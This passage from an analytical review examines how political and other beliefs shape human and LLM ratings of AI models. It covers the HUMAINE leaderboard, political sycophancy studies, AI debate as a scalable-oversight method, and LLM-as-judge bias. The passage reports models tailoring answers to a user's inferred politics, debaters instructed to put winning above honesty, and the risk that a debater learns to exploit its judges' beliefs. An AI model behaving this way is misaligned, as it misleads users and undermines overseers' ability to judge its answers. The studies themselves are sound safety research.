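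HUMAINE estimates these adjustments with partial pooling. For each axis, such as politics, the model estimates how much the groups tend to differ. It shrinks all the political adjustments towards zero if the votes show no consistent political differences, and shrinks them less if the differences are large. The prior distribution for the typical size of an adjustment has a mean of 0.08, so the model's starting assumption is that differences are a little smaller than those in the example.

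To estimate how a whole country would rank the models, Petrova and colleagues use post-stratification, which weights each group's adjustments by its share of the population. If 35% of the population were Republicans and 25% Democrats, the political adjustment for A in the example would average +0.01. Post-stratification corrects for having too many or too few Republicans in the sample, but not for any difference between Republicans who take surveys on Prolific and those who don't. Petrova and colleagues say they took the weights from census data, but neither country's census asks about party, so the political weights must have come from somewhere else.

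The statistical model also adds the adjustments together, which assumes that being a Republican makes the same difference at 25 as at 70. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at how often combinations of groups called a tie. Age and party hardly interacted in the United States but interacted more in the United Kingdom. But tie rates can't show which AI model a group prefers, so the check doesn't test the assumption directly.

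### Party mattered less than age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues measured disagreement by counting how many places each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average difference was 1.5 places for political groups, 1.3 for ethnic groups and 2.8 for age groups.

A model's ranking can vary widely with raters' age. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those over 55.

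The difference between the effects of politics and ethnicity on model rankings is too small to take seriously. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project covering 27 models and fewer votes, described disagreement between political groups as low and between ethnic groups as moderate. In the later paper, politics has the slightly larger effect.

Participants rated the models as tied on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for overall winner. Prolific suggests that the models may be about equally safe, or that the question often didn't apply. For example, someone who has asked two chatbots for a lasagne recipe has little reason to trust one more than the other.

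So many ties also make differences between groups harder to detect. With a 65% tie rate, the Republican adjustment in the example would raise A's chance of winning by only about two percentage points, from 17.5% to 19.6%, compared with five points for overall winner. Raters' beliefs might therefore affect their judgements of safety considerably without changing these votes much.

### What a shift of 1.5 places means

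A shift of 1.5 places could reflect a small effect of politics or none at all. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so a typical model appeared in about 160 of them, and the standard error of its win rate is almost four percentage points. If the 28 models' true win rates were spread evenly from 30% to 70%, neighbouring models would be only 1.5 percentage points apart, too close to rank reliably with this many votes.

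Chance alone would then move the average model about two places, even if every group had exactly the same preferences.

Partial pooling should remove some of this noise, which may be why the reported shifts for politics and ethnicity are below two places. Petrova and colleagues could estimate the remaining noise by shuffling the party labels among participants, refitting the model and measuring the shifts again, but they don't report such a test. The age groups were about the same size as the political ones, so noise should affect both similarly. The larger shift for age is therefore more likely to reflect a real difference.

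Even a real shift of 1.5 places would be hard to interpret as an effect of raters' beliefs, because HUMAINE records their party, which is only a rough proxy for what they believe. Two Republicans may disagree about tariffs, and both may have no opinion about what makes a chatbot's answer good.

Participants also had little occasion to apply their political beliefs. Prolific told them to choose any topic relevant to their "work, studies, hobbies, or daily life". A language model classified the conversations, and the most common subjects were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%). Its instructions listed 20 subjects, including law and religion, but not politics. If 5% of conversations were political, and party changed a model's chance of winning those by 20 percentage points, its overall chance of winning would change by only one point. HUMAINE can therefore show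 that party makes little difference to rankings based on everyday conversation, but not that it makes little difference to judgements of political answers.

Rankings can also stay the same even when raters' beliefs affect every vote. If all the models lean left to about the same degree, Republicans may like all of them less than Democrats do and still rank them in the same order. Raters' beliefs change a ranking only if some models fit one side's views better than others do.

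However, a small average difference can hide a large one for a single group. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided votes from the public leaderboard LMArena by prompt language. The pooled votes favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, although it did considerably worse in some languages. The mix of models with the highest win rate in its worst language group contained four models. The paper did not divide voters by politics, but an average over eight political groups could hide a dissatisfied minority in the same way.

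### Stable rankings from raters who disagree

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) showed raters fixed transcripts of political debates. They collected 192 debates about the British government's role in healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems, built from three language models in three configurations each.

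Robinson and colleagues asked raters to read excerpts from two debates and say which of two speakers was more persuasive, or that they were equally persuasive. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.188). Yet when the researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the three political groups, all three rankings were close to the overall one.

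The table converts the published distances into the number of debater pairs, out of a possible 231, that each group ordered differently from the overall ranking.

| Raters | Judgements | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 4,773 | 7 |
| Centre-leaning | 3,582 | 8 |
| Right-leaning | 1,341 | 25 |
| Aged 51–60 | 1,425 | 19 |
| Aged 61–70 | 795 | 24 |
| Over 70 | 174 | 51 |

Raters can often disagree on single items and still produce a stable ranking, because random disagreements cancel out over many votes. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of preferring debater X to debater Y. Two raters will make the same choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more often than if they tossed coins. But each debater in the study appeared in 882 judgements, enough to estimate a 60% win rate with a standard error of less than two percentage points.

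Averaging would not remove a disagreement between left and right, so the similar rankings suggest that most of the disagreement had little to do with politics. The AI systems also took the top nine places overall, and 117 of the 231 pairs match an AI system with a student. If every group found the AI systems more persuasive than the students, the groups would agree on the order of more than half of the pairs.

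Right-leaning raters differed most from the overall ranking, but there were few of them, and the table shows that small groups tend to differ more whatever defines them. People aged 51 to 60 made about as many judgements as right-leaning raters and put 19 pairs in a different order, compared with 25 for right-leaning raters. The overall ranking also includes each group's own votes, and left-leaning raters cast almost half of all votes. Robinson and colleagues warn that they did not compare the distances with what chance would produce, and that studying the political differences requires a larger, more balanced sample.

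Both speakers in a comparison argued for the same side, so the study also could not detect the most likely effect of belief, which is that left-wing raters favour left-wing speakers over right-wing ones. Raters with different politics mostly agreed about which debaters were persuasive when the side was fixed, but the study didn't test whether they would agree when comparing a left-wing argument with a right-wing one.

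### When raters write their own prompts

Another advantage of fixed transcripts is that everyone judges the same text. In HUMAINE, both models received the same messages within a conversation, but Republicans and Democrats wrote different messages. If the two parties prefer different models, they may have judged similar answers differently or received different answers.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gives a reason to worry that model rankings change with the raters' politics. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to want. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models to political questionnaires, changing only what the user said about themselves. Their main test used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had differed most, and measured whether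 each model's answers were closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents.

| Introduction before the question | Share of answers closer to Democrats', across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction reduced the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On their main measure of distance from each party's answers, Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved 8.0 times as far towards a Republican as towards a Democrat. That ratio is unstable because the shift towards Democrats was small. When they repeated the experiment, that shift averaged zero over four runs, while the shift away from Democrats under the Republican introduction hardly changed.

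Törnberg and Schimmel think the asymmetry arises because models already predict that an unidentified questioner wants a left-leaning answer. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. With no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The share rose to 87% with the Democratic introduction and fell to 19% with the Republican one.

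Other results make this explanation less certain. When the models described the likely questioner, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or similar person. But the models placed this person at 3.9, near the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The models may have named the Democratic answer because they considered it correct and assumed that a researcher would want the correct answer. A model might also read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed to the results.

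HUMAINE's participants probably seldom stated their party before asking a question, so any shifts there are likely to be much smaller than these. But these shifts show that a model can answer the same political question differently when only the user's identity changes, and ordinary messages can contain hints about who the user is.

Models also differ in which hints about a user's politics they respond to. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues gave 13 models news items about policy, with either a description of the user's political type or a first-person statement of opinion. All 13 shifted towards the position associated with the user's type. Llama 3.3 70B was among the least affected by the type but the most affected by a stated opinion, while Kimi K2.5 moved strongly towards the user's type but away from the stated opinion. LLM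 judges scored these shifts, and their scores agreed only moderately with human scores in a small check (correlation 0.63), so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

Models that adapt their answers to users' politics could create a political difference in rankings or hide one. A model that adapts to Republicans but not to Democrats might rank higher among Republicans even if members of both parties would judge any given answer identically. If a model adapts to both, each side gets answers it likes, and the two parties may rank the model equally highly even if they would disagree sharply about the same answer. The small political shifts in HUMAINE's rankings are compatible with either effect.

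The problem is probably greater in conversations about contested subjects. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) had 1,500 people choose their own topics and rate the models' answers, with a focus on controversies and questions of value. It links every rating to a detailed profile of the rater, so researchers can examine what different people asked. But adjusting for the topic would not be enough, because two people can ask about gun control in words that reveal opposite views.

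A better test would have members of both parties grade the same saved conversations, including some written by the other party's members. Suppose Republicans prefer model A in 55% of their own conversations and Democrats prefer it in 45% of theirs. If Democrats grading the Republicans' conversations also prefer A 55% of the time, the difference comes from the conversations, but if they prefer it only 45% of the time, the difference comes from the raters.

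## Judges with opposed prior beliefs decide AI debates

Experiments on AI debate use factual claims that researchers have already checked, so researchers can count how often people with different beliefs get the answer wrong. This is usually impossible when Republicans and Democrats disagree about which chatbot gave the better answer, because that question has no correct answer to check them against.

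### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a language model, picks one. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors, a problem called scalable oversight. A person who can't check an answer herself may still follow the argument when one debater points out a flaw in the other's evidence. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Irving and Askell warned that the honest debater could lose this advantage if the judge has enough confirmation bias.

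Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system (the consultant) argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. Consultancy is meant to represent ordinary training on human feedback, where a rater sees only the model's own argument for its answer. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. Poor results under consultancy are therefore partly due to the design.

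Carro and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently help otherwise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a way to label answers for training. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped there only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

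### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and selected 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The researchers took 121 claims from a fact-checked dataset, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness."

A judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident she was, from 0 to 100. One or two copies of GPT-4o then argued over three rounds while she asked questions, and she judged the claim again. The models could cite web sources, including misinformation that the researchers had collected to support the false side. They also told the models to put winning ahead of complete honesty. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

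| Judges and protocol | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Sceptical, debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate helped the two groups almost equally. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless say that mainstream judges benefited most, because they compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, a difference of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose 6.9 points under debate and fell 7.5 under consultancy, and the remaining 0.8 points come from a small difference in accuracy at the start.

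Consultancy hurt mainstream judges because they trusted consultants who argued for the false answer. Mainstream judges ended up agreeing with these consultants in 71% of sessions, and sceptics did in 53%. When the consultant argued for the true answer, mainstream judges agreed in 86% of sessions and sceptics in 82%. Rahman and colleagues' data show a lot of deference to consultants who disagreed with the judge, although the paper suggests that judges often resist them. Judges who started out right gave up the correct answer in 51% of sessions with a consultant who argued against it.

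Debate's advantage also depends on how often the consultant is right. If mainstream judges trusted every consultant as much as they did here, a consultant that was right 90% of the time would bring their accuracy to about 80%, compared with 71% with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the consultant were right about 74% of the time. A supervisor may not know how honest her AI adviser is, so there is good reason to test a consultant that is right half the time, but the result does not show that debate beats a mostly reliable adviser.

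Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to protocols at random, which is another weakness in the comparison. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy before the debates (63.2%) was close to accuracy before consultancy (61.4%), so the chosen judges probably didn't know much more about COVID-19 than the full group. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already practised during consultancy.

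### Does debate equalise the two groups?

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate equalises the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges. They tested this with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that a judge is right about a claim:

logit(p) = β0 + β1·belief + β2·protocol + β3·belief·protocol + β4·LLM experience + u

Here u is each judge's own tendency to be right, and β3 measures how much the gap between the groups changes with the protocol. Mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times those of sceptics under consultancy and 1.10 times those of sceptics under debate. The interaction, reported as an odds ratio, is 1.55 (95% interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13).

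An interval that includes 1 is compatible with debate making no difference to the gap. The gap under consultancy was not significant either (p = 0.11), so it isn't clear that there was an inequality to remove. The lack of a significant gap under debate doesn't show that the groups were equal, because the interval for the debate odds ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, mainstream judges could be right anywhere from 61% to 79% of the time.

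The model also has no random effects for claims, although many judges saw the same claims and some claims were surely harder than others. The odds ratios for the two protocols are harder to compare because their separate regressions adjust for different variables, politics in one and whether judges live in a city, a suburb or the countryside in the other.

A more basic problem is that the judges' general views of COVID-19 hardly predicted their answers. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right only 2.2 percentage points more often than sceptics. Many claims favour neither side. One is that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure, and someone who distrusts vaccines has no obvious reason to want that to be true or false. Rahman and colleagues compared the accuracy of mainstream and sceptical judges, which does not test whether either group favours claims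 that suit its views. To test that, they would have to label each claim by the side it suits.

### Who changes their mind, and how sure they are

Each judge's first answer to a claim measures her prior belief about it more directly. Rahman and colleagues counted belief reversals, the sessions in which a judge's answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Share of sessions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
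|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Sceptical, debate | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 19.9% | 14.9% |

Debate corrected no more errors than consultancy did. Its advantage was that it led fewer judges away from correct answers, probably because one debater always argued for the correct answer. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence (up to 40) switched after a debate, compared with 33% of those with high confidence (above 70).

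To measure confidence calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reports 50% confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, which made their confidence less informative than reporting 50% every time.

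### Can a model with a persona replace the person?

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs, and had it judge the same claims. These persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when the debaters did not. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

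The personas may not explain the extra accuracy, because the prompts differed in other ways. Judges with personas were also told to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source, and to challenge claims that lacked one. Their debaters also had more detailed instructions about evidence. For a fair comparison, judges without personas would need the same instructions.

The persona-based judges also did poorly at reproducing the verdicts of the people they represented. After debates, they agreed with the matched person 66.1% of the time, while GPT-4o without a persona did so 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are usually right will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. With accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% and unrelated errors, they would agree about 61% of the time, which is a more suitable baseline than the 50% expected from coin tosses that Rahman and colleagues use.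 The persona-based judges only slightly exceeded it. Personas helped more under consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

A perfect copy of the human judges would have been right 70.1% of the time, so the extra accuracy shows that the imitation was imperfect. This may not matter to a developer who only wants correct labels, but it would matter a good deal to a researcher who wanted to know how sceptics respond to a debate, since she would mispredict the verdict of about one person in three. Two people with the same beliefs might not agree much more often than two times in three, so a fair test would also measure how often such people agree with each other.

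### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues chose topics where a general belief makes a specific error likely. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about 10 technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. For example, someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other statement in that pair says that the United States banned these flights.

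Participants reported their general belief, which was either correct ("grounded") or wrong ("erroneous"), and chose between two specific statements. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each person saw only one debate, which avoided practice effects and repeated measurements. The study dropped recruits who failed an attention check or rushed, and removed others at random to balance the two groups, leaving 507 of about 690. The published results for its five conditions cover 493 people.

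Three of those conditions were identical up to this point, and two of them later added a group discussion. The table shows answers given before any discussion, with p-values adjusted for multiple tests by Holm's method.

| Condition | People | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | 0.028 |
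| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two LLMs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 | 1.0 |

The main result, a rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, is the largest gain in the three debate conditions. The starting score was unusually low, and the 92 people could have reached the final score by guessing. Pooling the three conditions gives a better estimate. Of 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it, with 58 switching to the right answer and 25 switching away from it. The pooled gain of 10.1 percentage points is smaller than the 16.3 points in the main result, but it is stronger evidence that debate helps people, since chance would very rarely produce a split of 58 to 25.

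Whether debate beats consultancy is less certain. A significant change under debate and a non-significant one under consultancy do not show that the two differ significantly, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of the difference for people. The pooled improvement under debate exceeds the change under consultancy by 12.7 points, but the standard error is about 8 and only 80 people were in consultancy, so the difference could be due to chance.

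In the fifth condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was almost the same as in the debate-only condition but not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues infer that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to 13 percentage points.

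Beliefs mattered much more here than in the COVID-19 study. Across the same three debate conditions combined, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 70.2% among people with a correct general belief and from 28.0% to 44.1% among people with a wrong one. Debate narrowed the gap from 37 percentage points to 26. Some narrowing is expected because people who are usually wrong have more room to improve. In the debate-only condition, the improvement among people with wrong beliefs was not statistically significant after correction.

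Rahman and colleagues studied contentious beliefs, but these barely predicted the judges' answers. The beliefs that Carro and colleagues studied predicted answers well, but people could probably give them up without much discomfort, since few have strong feelings about mirror molecules. Neither study shows how debate affects someone who is strongly committed to a false belief.

The rules may also have made the false side easier to spot. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from its assigned general belief. In one debate, the first speaker cited Concorde's commercial service, and the second had to maintain that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speed. The second speaker could have told a subtler lie about American policy if it had been free to admit that Concorde existed.

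### Juries, votes and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups do better than individuals by sorting 216 existing participants into 72 groups of three. The share of groups with a correct majority rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, the share rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both increases were significant after correction (p = 0.028).

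Weighted voting did best, but by only two groups, with 47 correct against 45. In a group of three, a weighted vote changes the outcome only if one person is more confident than the other two combined, which is uncommon. Sorting the same people into different groups might have erased or reversed the difference.

Voting helps only if people are right more often than not. For three independent judges who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

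p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each member of a group has a 70% chance of voting correctly, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if each has a 44% chance, the majority is right only 41% of the time. The human groups followed this pattern. After the debate, groups in which most members held a correct general belief voted correctly 83.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most held a wrong one. A jury drawn from people who share a mistaken belief would therefore tend to confirm the mistake, even after a debate that had corrected some of its members.

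Discussion after the debate did not help people. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% when they talked to one another, and from 54.3% to 57.1% when they talked to two LLMs. Their confidence rose by about five points in both cases. Consultancy raised confidence more, from 57 to 73, while accuracy fell slightly. Confidence after a debate still gave some indication of accuracy. People who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

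### LLM judges and assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues had LLM judges decide the same debates with and without assigned beliefs. They assigned beliefs mainly through a prompt that stated a correct or wrong general belief and told the model to respond "authentically from this perspective". The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate.

| LLM judge | No assigned belief | Correct belief | Wrong belief |
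|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 → 90.4 | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 78.9 | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 → 84.8 | 89.9 → 94.9 | 17.7 → 26.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 → 96.0 | 99.0 → 100 | 6.1 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 → 91.3 | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly (p = 0.044 after correction). Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed significance (p = 0.068), but both changes deserve about the same trust. Before correction, an exact test gives p-values of about 0.007 and 0.017, and Carro and colleagues corrected the two models' results in separate families of tests. Consultancy also lowered Claude's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = 0.041).

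Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to them in ability. They call this explanation tentative and didn't vary the gap in ability directly. GPT-5.2 began with nearly the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4, yet it improved.

Debate moved GPT-5.2 further towards its assigned belief. The gap between the two versions with opposed beliefs grew from 70 points to 94. Claude moved the same way, but by less. The instructions provide a simpler explanation for this than polarisation of the kind Lord and colleagues claimed to find in students. The prompt told the models to take their assigned belief into account and ignore their general knowledge, but allowed them to change their minds for strong enough reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o may simply have made more use of that permission.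 Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may show how models handle conflicting instructions.

Assigned beliefs also affected the models' judgements much more than people's own beliefs affected theirs. Before the debate, Claude was right 78 percentage points more often when assigned a correct belief than when assigned a wrong one. The gap between people with correct beliefs and people with wrong ones was 37 points. A researcher who used such models to predict how mistaken people respond to debate would greatly overestimate how mistaken those people were at the start.

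For three small open models, Carro and colleagues also tried two other ways to assign beliefs: adding demographic details to the prompt, and changing the model's internal activations through a method called persona capping. In persona capping, the researchers find a direction in the activations that distinguishes a persona's answers from the default assistant's, then prevent the activations from falling below a set level along that direction. Capping alone produced answers that matched the assigned belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the belief prompt and 79% for all three methods together. Capping also reduced the accuracy of one model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3% with no intervention to 61.5% with a persona that should have made it well informed.

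The order of the arguments greatly affected these small models' accuracy. Without an assigned belief, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% and 42.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, found the opposite bias in debates where speakers took turns, with judges favouring the second debater. Researchers testing for belief effects in LLM judges therefore need to show them every debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did.

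The earlier paper also found that models allowed to choose a side tended to pick the one that matched the judge's persona, even when it conflicted with their own prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues prevented this by assigning the sides and hiding the judges' beliefs from the debaters. In training, though, a debater rewarded for winning could learn its judges' beliefs from their verdicts and exploit those beliefs.

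### Panels of LLM judges

Panels of three Claude judges with assigned beliefs gained little accuracy from voting. The share of correct decisions rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with ordinary votes and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted votes, but neither increase was significant. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them adds few independent opinions.

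When the panels had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion (p = 0.022). The scoring may explain much of this decline, because Carro and colleagues counted panels that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and 24 went from a correct majority to a wrong verdict or none.

Discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in panels of seven judges with different models and demographic personas. In similar panels made up only of Claude judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse panels varied both models and personas, so the result does not show which of the two helped.

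Carro and colleagues also suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in panels of identical models. In three-judge panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct belief 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, but this difference was far from significant after correction. The evidence that judges conform is much stronger, since those in the minority were about three times as likely to switch as those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2%), whichever answer was right.

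Without an assigned belief, the five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of questions correctly before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate could therefore correct few of their answers but could mislead them on many. Oversight is harder when training has left a judge confidently wrong, and telling a well-informed model to act mistaken may be a poor way to study such judges.

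## LLM judges and the beliefs they acquired in training

The beliefs an LLM judge acquired in training could affect its grades in ordinary use because, unlike assigned beliefs, they don't require a special prompt. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang et al., 2026) tested for this effect by asking models how persuasive an argument was.

### Rating arguments regardless of agreement

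Zahraei and colleagues' dataset, ConvinceQA, has 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 442 are misinformation, 348 are harmful (such as stereotypes about a group) and 473 are subjective. Each claim has arguments for and against it with matching structures, ranging from one-sentence assertions to well-crafted cases. LLM judges rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7. Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to assess the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed.

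In one minimal pair, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. It justified the 6 by citing the sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence mentions neither. Human raters gave both sentences a 1 because neither contains an argument.

Zahraei and colleagues measured the effect across a set of claims by subtracting the average score of the original claims from the average score of their negations. The table shows this gap for harmful claims under the first prompt.

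| Judge | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 2.56 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.78 |

All 15 models in the study scored the negations higher, whichever prompt they got. The largest gap was 3.4 points, more than half of the scale's six-point range. Larger models did no better. DeepSeek V3.2, by far the largest model in the table, had almost the largest gap, and the smallest model had the smallest.

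In each of these pairs, the original claim is one the models had learned to reject, and its negation is the acceptable one. A judge that rated denials higher, whatever they denied, would therefore also produce a gap. Pairs that start from a true claim would rule out this explanation.

### What the judges wrote about their scores

Zahraei and colleagues also analysed the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion at 5 or more. Of these explanations, 1% cited specific studies that the assertion didn't mention, 11% appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus, and the remaining 88% acknowledged that the assertion lacked evidence, despite the high score. One model gave a 6 to the claim that you can't tell people's sexual orientation from how they look or act. Its explanation called the claim a "generally accepted truth" but also noted that nothing supported it.

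The 88% is a share of the high-scoring assertions, so it doesn't mean the judges were wrong 88% of the time. An LLM's explanation may also have little to do with how it arrived at the score. If the explanations are accurate, they suggest that many of the judges scored how readily people would accept the claim rather than what they were asked to score.

None of the four prompts removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues report that telling judges to set agreement aside made the gap larger in 35% to 43% of conditions. If the instruction had no effect, the gap would still be larger in about half of conditions by chance, so the instruction may do nothing or help a little.

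### Where in training the gap grows

Tulu 3 is a language model whose developers released a copy after each stage of its later training, so Zahraei and colleagues could measure the gap in each copy. The table shows the results for the first prompt.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Harmful claims | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 1.97 | 2.44 |
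| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks with answers a program can check, such as maths | 2.38 | 3.14 |

The other three prompts gave a similar pattern. The gap widened when the model learned from preferences, then hardly changed. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation amplifies the effect, and that the cause is the training data, not the method. The table is decent evidence for the first conclusion but not for the second, since each stage changed both the data and the method. Separating them would require running preference optimisation on data without harmful claims or misinformation. The comparison also begins after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how much of the gap came from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

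Preference training could widen the gap without strengthening the model's beliefs, by teaching it to use the ends of the scale more often.

The training data could still matter. Zahraei and colleagues examined WildJailbreak, a dataset that developers use to train models to refuse harmful requests. It contains 42 claims of white superiority for models to refuse, but none of Black superiority. They think imbalances like this explain some odd results from a second set of minimal pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in the social group they mention. Gemma-2-9B gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1, on the grounds that the second sentence perpetuated racism. The explanation is plausible, but Zahraei and colleagues link WildJailbreak to the training of OLMo and other models, whereas this example comes from Gemma. Retraining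 one model on balanced data would test the explanation properly.

### Do true claims deserve higher scores?

Scores of 1 and 6 for the two sentences would be sensible if "persuasive" meant "likely to convince a reader", since most readers would sooner accept that bleach can't cure COVID-19 than that it can. But the judges were told to assess rhetoric alone, and the human raters evidently didn't use that definition. The judges may have learned a rule of thumb that accurate statements deserve good marks, which would work well in most grading.

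To answer this objection, Zahraei and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on synthetic documents about a fictional person, Dr Soriel Anvik. They trained one version of the model on documents that praised him and another on documents that criticised him. Since there are no facts about Anvik, neither version can be more accurate about him than the other.

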